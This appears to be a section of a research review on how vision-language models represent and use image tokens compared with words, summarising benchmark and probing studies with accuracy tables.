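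The strongest results for early alignment, from Wybitul and colleagues and Feucht and colleagues, make it hard to argue that image tokens acquire their linguistic content only in the middle layers. The two studies use different models and methods, and neither depends on a judge accepting one loosely related word out of five. Their results are convincing mainly for common objects and animals, and may not extend to every model design. The four models that Feucht and colleagues studied all had encoders trained together with the language model, which could have taught the encoders to produce word-like content. Gemma 3's encoder stayed frozen, but it had already learned from captions.

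A model can hold information about an image in its early layers and use it only in later ones. Neo and colleagues' blocking experiments suggested that LLaVA-1.5 mostly collects an object's identity in the middle layers, and most verbalization heads are in later layers still. The route the information takes also depends on the question. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) traced this route in Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and LLaVA-1.5 by copying vectors between runs. For questions about how objects are related, the information went from the image tokens through the question's text to the final position, but for object recognition it bypassed the question's text. So no single layer can mark the point where a model starts to use visual information.

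Applying Feucht and colleagues' edits to a few layers at a time could provide a more direct test. If replacing "ant" with "iPod" only in the first few layers changed the description, either the early layers used the content or the edit persisted in the residual stream until the late heads read it. If the description still changed when the added direction was removed before the late layers, the early layers would have to be using the content.

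## Whether models treat a picture as they treat the word for it

If a picture of a cat entered a model as exactly the vector for "cat", the layers would have to treat the two alike, and replacing the word in a question with the picture wouldn't change the answer. But the answer could also stay the same if the two vectors were far apart, because a layer may respond only to a direction they share, as "cat" and the cat patch do in the earlier toy space. Equal accuracy with words and pictures therefore doesn't prove that they share a location, and the causes of unequal accuracy have to be worked out case by case.

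### Pictures in place of words

In *TokenSwap*, Hua, Bishop and colleagues (2026) took multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a knowledge test covering 57 subjects, and replaced words such as "cards" and "gas tank" with generated pictures. They used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to choose the words and filter the results. A question passed only if Gemini judged that each picture kept the sentence's meaning, answered the original question correctly, failed when the chosen words were deleted, and succeeded again when captions of the pictures replaced them. This left 1,516 questions with an average of 4.6 pictures each.

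All 42 models tested did worse with the pictures. The accuracy gap ranged from 4.2 percentage points for Gemini 3 Flash to 47.4 for InternVL2-8B and averaged 19.6. Across nine of the models, it was 13.5 points for questions with one picture and around 20 for questions with more. The gap grows more slowly than it would if each picture independently made a question unanswerable 13.5% of the time, in which case four pictures would do so 44% of the time. The filter may be the reason, because it requires the answer to depend on the replaced word when there is only one, but when there are several, the answer need only depend on them together, not necessarily on each one.

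The researchers ran two controls on the same nine models. In one, they kept the text and added blank white images of the same size, to test whether longer input alone lowers accuracy. In the other, they replaced each word with an image of the written word. The table shows accuracy for six of the models.

| Model | Text | Text and blank images | Images of written words | Pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
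| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.4% | 98.3% | 97.6% | 92.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.0% | 98.1% | 97.6% | 90.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.5% | 93.5% | 91.7% | 88.4% |
| InternVL3-78B | 94.3% | 93.8% | 87.3% | 68.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 70.7% | 71.4% | 69.0% | 52.3% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 71.0% | 70.2% | 31.5% | 30.1% |

Input length clearly doesn't explain the drop in accuracy. For seven of the nine models, most of the drop appears only when a picture of the thing replaces an image of its name. Both reach the model as image tokens, so the drop must come mainly from difficulty working out which concept the picture stands for. But LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy fell almost to the 25% expected from guessing even when the images showed written words, perhaps because it can't handle images in the middle of a sentence. The blank images all came before the question, so they don't test this explanation.

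Some of the pictures are also unclear to people. Two annotators, choosing from four options, picked the intended concept 92% and 89% of the time. A gap of a few points, such as Gemini 3 Flash's, might therefore reflect the pictures more than the model. The size of the gap also depends on the filter. When the researchers rebuilt the test with GPT-5-mini instead of Gemini as the filter, Gemini 3 Flash's gap rose to 7.7 points, though the ranking of the nine models stayed the same.

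Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, had an average gap of 10.1 points, compared with 25.5 for the others. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step did not reliably narrow the gap: it widened by about 3 points in one version of Qwen3-VL and narrowed by about as much in another. The reasoning models' smaller gap may come from their training, as the researchers suggest, but these models are also stronger in general.

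Training on questions with swapped-in pictures also raised InternVL3-8B's accuracy with pictures from 43.8% to 51.8%, while its accuracy with text barely changed. The training may have moved the model's image vectors closer to the word vectors, or made the model better at using the image vectors without moving them.

### The same text as tokens and as pixels

A picture of a card can suggest "ace", "spade" or "poker", but an image of a written sentence has one correct reading. In *Reading, Not Thinking*, Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the same problems as text and as images of that text. The table shows their accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. In the last column, the model transcribed the image and then solved its transcript as text.

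| Model | Text | Image | Image, with the instruction as text | Transcribed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95.8% | 96.5% | 85.1% | 68.2% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.2% | 94.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 95.1% | 94.9% | 4.5% | 96.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 93.6% | 30.7% | 39.6% | 94.8% |
| InternVL3-8B | 78.0% | 42.5% | 49.5% | 87.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 19.5% | 24.8% | 20.2% | 20.2% |
| Pixtral-12B | 3.8% | 8.1% | 4.9% | 55.1% |

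Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy fell 63 points when problems were given as images instead of text. The model could read the images, since it solved 94.8% of the problems when working from its own transcripts of them. But its answers averaged 617 characters for text and only 32 for images, which is too short to write out the steps of a calculation. Sun and colleagues conclude that image input makes models skip their reasoning, and that this causes most of the accuracy gap.

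The figures for Qwen2.5-VL-32B suggest that the format of the request can matter more than the pixels. The maths problem was an image in both of the middle columns, but accuracy fell from 94.9% to 4.5% when the instruction was text. Pixtral's 3.8% on plain text suggests that models can also give short answers when there is no image.

Sun and colleagues also classified 5,245 errors. Calculation errors made up 11.1% of the errors on text and 16.7% of those on images, while the shares of factual and reasoning errors hardly changed. They infer that images don't impair the models' knowledge or logic. But if a model makes twice as many errors on images, a constant share means twice as many factual errors.

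To restore the reasoning, the researchers took a model's own correct solutions to text problems and trained it to produce them when shown images of the same problems. Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on images of GSM8K problems rose from 30.7% to 92.7%. They trained only the language model and kept the vision encoder frozen, so the image tokens probably entered the language model at the same positions in the embedding space as before.

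Training Qwen3-VL-8B on MMLU instead narrowed its gap on that test from 7.4 points to 0.5, but mostly by lowering its accuracy on text from 78.4% to 72.2%.

The appearance of the text also matters. A handwriting-style font lowered accuracy by up to 38 points, although the two models checked for misreading got at most 6.1% of the words wrong. On questions about scientific papers, every model tested did better with images of the real pages than with text. GPT-5.2 scored 77.3% with images and 51.9% with text. Sun and colleagues suspect that models have seen many such pages in training. Models also differ widely on the same material. *VISTA-Bench* (2026) reports that turning text into images lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's score by 1.6 points and GPT-5.2's by 11.7. The gap between images and text reverses with the kind of document, so a fixed distance between the two could not explain it.

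### Facts about pictured things

Venhoff and colleagues proposed that LLaVA models recognise a pictured glacier only after the layers that would have recalled which country it is in. They based this on a comparison of 14 models on 1,000 factual questions each. The researchers first asked each model to name the thing in the picture and discarded the question if it got the name wrong. They then compared its answers with those of its text-only counterpart, which received the name in words. Eleven models did worse with pictures. LLaVA-MORE scored 23% with pictures and 41% with words, but Gemma 3 12B scored 40% either way, and the largest Qwen2.5-VL did slightly better with pictures. Four of the eleven drops were only 2 to 4 points, so chance may account for some of them.

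For LLaVA, the text score comes from the original language model, before any training on images. That training could have erased some facts, so LLaVA might do worse even if it received the name as text. *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (2026) likewise notes that earlier studies lack a direct, controlled comparison of pictured and named entities. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (2026) describes a cleaner design, which keeps the same model and picture but adds the entity's name to a question that the model got wrong despite recognising the entity. If the model then answers correctly, it had stored the fact but had not retrieved it when given only the picture.

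Venhoff and colleagues trained their probes on the positions of the question's words, not on the image tokens. The probes' failure in LLaVA's early layers seemed to show late recognition, but it shows only that the object's identity had not yet reached the question's words. The image tokens could still have held it, which would fit the successful early probes in LLaVA-NeXT.

This kind of delay can also occur without an image. Text-only models have trouble with questions such as "Who was the mother of the transistor's inventor?" because they must identify the inventor before they can look up the mother. *Hopping Too Late* (2024) found that copying a vector from a later layer back into an earlier one often lets the model answer correctly. The words in these questions have ordinary rows in the embedding table, so late recall of a fact is not evidence that an image token is in the wrong place.

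If timing is the problem, writing the name should help, because the name then passes through the early layers as text. Venhoff and colleagues asked the models to describe the picture and identify the entity before answering. Pixtral-12B rose from 36% to 48% with pictures, while its text counterpart rose only from 41% to 45% when asked to reason first. LLaVA-1.5-7B fell from 19% to 18%. The gains fit the timing account and Sun and colleagues' account equally well, because the instruction also makes the model reason at greater length.

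Many failures happen even earlier, at recognition. *Find the Clue, Not the Scene* (2026) tested four recent reasoning models, including Gemma 4 12B, on questions that refer to an entity only through a picture. Failure to recognise the entity accounted for 76.3% of the wrong answers, and the models answered most of those questions correctly when given its name. *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that accuracy on encyclopedic questions fell by 8 to 28 points when a picture replaced the name of a cultural concept, and that all the models had trouble identifying the concepts from pictures. Venhoff and colleagues excluded such cases, so their account covers only failures after recognition.

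### Telling pictures from text

When Shanbhag and colleagues replaced PaliGemma's image tokens with word vectors, attention to those positions rose. The same happened in Qwen2-VL-2B and a larger PaliGemma. In the two smaller models, attention to the other image tokens stayed nearly the same. The researchers explain the rise by "semantic density". In their account, image tokens arrive with their meaning already built up, while a plain word vector still needs processing and so attracts attention.

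The experiment can't establish this, because the swap may also have changed the content at those positions. A word vector surrounded by image tokens might attract attention simply because it is unlike its neighbours. Inserting unrelated words would help separate the effects of text and content. The experiment measured only attention, in about 100 examples, and not whether the answers changed.

The result does suggest that models respond to whether a vector looks like text or an image, and some tasks require this. Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2026), in *Source-Modality Monitoring in Vision-Language Models*, paired photographs with captions that described something else, then asked 11 models what was in the image or what was in the caption. They scored each model by

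selectivity = share of answers from the requested source − share from the other source

A score of 1 is perfect and 0 means no preference. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored close to 1, while many smaller models often reported the wrong source.

Models like these receive special tokens that mark where an image begins and ends, and the prompt labels the caption. When the researchers removed or swapped these markers, selectivity fell but stayed above zero in the three models they examined. Accuracy on questions about the image hardly changed, but accuracy on captions fell to around chance. Nothing about a short sentence identifies it as a caption, and when the prompt called it "text" instead, Qwen2.5-VL-32B did almost as well without the marker.

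The models could use the vectors themselves to distinguish image tokens from text tokens. At the input, two tokens of the same kind had an average cosine similarity of 0.21, compared with 0.02 for an image token and a text token, and a linear probe classified new examples perfectly. The models might also use other cues, such as the far greater number of image tokens.

Some of the information in the markers spreads to the content. Hua, Yun and Pavlick ran the models with markers, saved the hidden vectors of the image and caption, and put those vectors into a run without markers. In Gemma and Qwen, selectivity for captions recovered from near zero to about 0.6. A caption token's vector in the middle layers therefore reflects its source as well as its meaning.

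They could also reverse the models' answers by adding one learned vector to the image's markers and another to the caption's. In Qwen2.5-VL-32B, selectivity fell close to −1 for changes across a broad range of early and middle layers. But they trained the vectors to produce this reversal, so the vectors might work like a soft prompt to answer from the other source.

If a picture and its caption had identical vectors, it would be harder for these models to distinguish them. Some separation between images and text is therefore useful, and a model that ignored it completely would fail to tell the two apart.

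### Comparing behaviour with position

van Sprang, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *Same Content, Different Answers*, measured behaviour and position in the same models. They gave 15 models questions as text, as images and as a mixture, and kept only those questions that a model could transcribe perfectly. The share of questions with the same answer in all three forms ranged from 6.6% for DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny to 90.7% for GPT-5-mini.

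For the open models, they then averaged the image tokens of each of 1,000 labelled photographs. They compared this average with the average text vector of each label and counted how often the photograph's own label was the most similar. A shared offset distorts this count less than it distorts a raw cosine. Models with more correct matches also gave more consistent answers.

The correlation may only reflect that stronger models do better at both. DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny scored 29.5% on four-option questions in plain text, hardly better than guessing, and a model that guesses independently each time would give the same answer to all three forms of a question only about 6% of the time. Guessing is therefore enough to explain its inconsistency, wherever its image and text vectors lie. Van Sprang and colleagues suggest testing for causation by training the image and text vectors to be more similar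 and seeing whether the answers become more consistent.

Even a positive result would be hard to interpret. In a further experiment, Sun and colleagues trained only Qwen3-VL-8B's vision encoder, which changes the image tokens, and accuracy on images of maths problems rose from 30.7% to 85.3%. Training only the language model had raised it to 92.7%. Since training either part can fix the behaviour, a successful fix doesn't show which part was at fault.

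*Modality Collapse as Mismatched Decoding* (2026) reports that training a multimodal model to recognise emotions raised its accuracy on that task from 17.3% to 61.8%, while a probe extracting information from the model improved by only 7.5%. Most of that information had apparently been available before training, but the model had not learned to use it.
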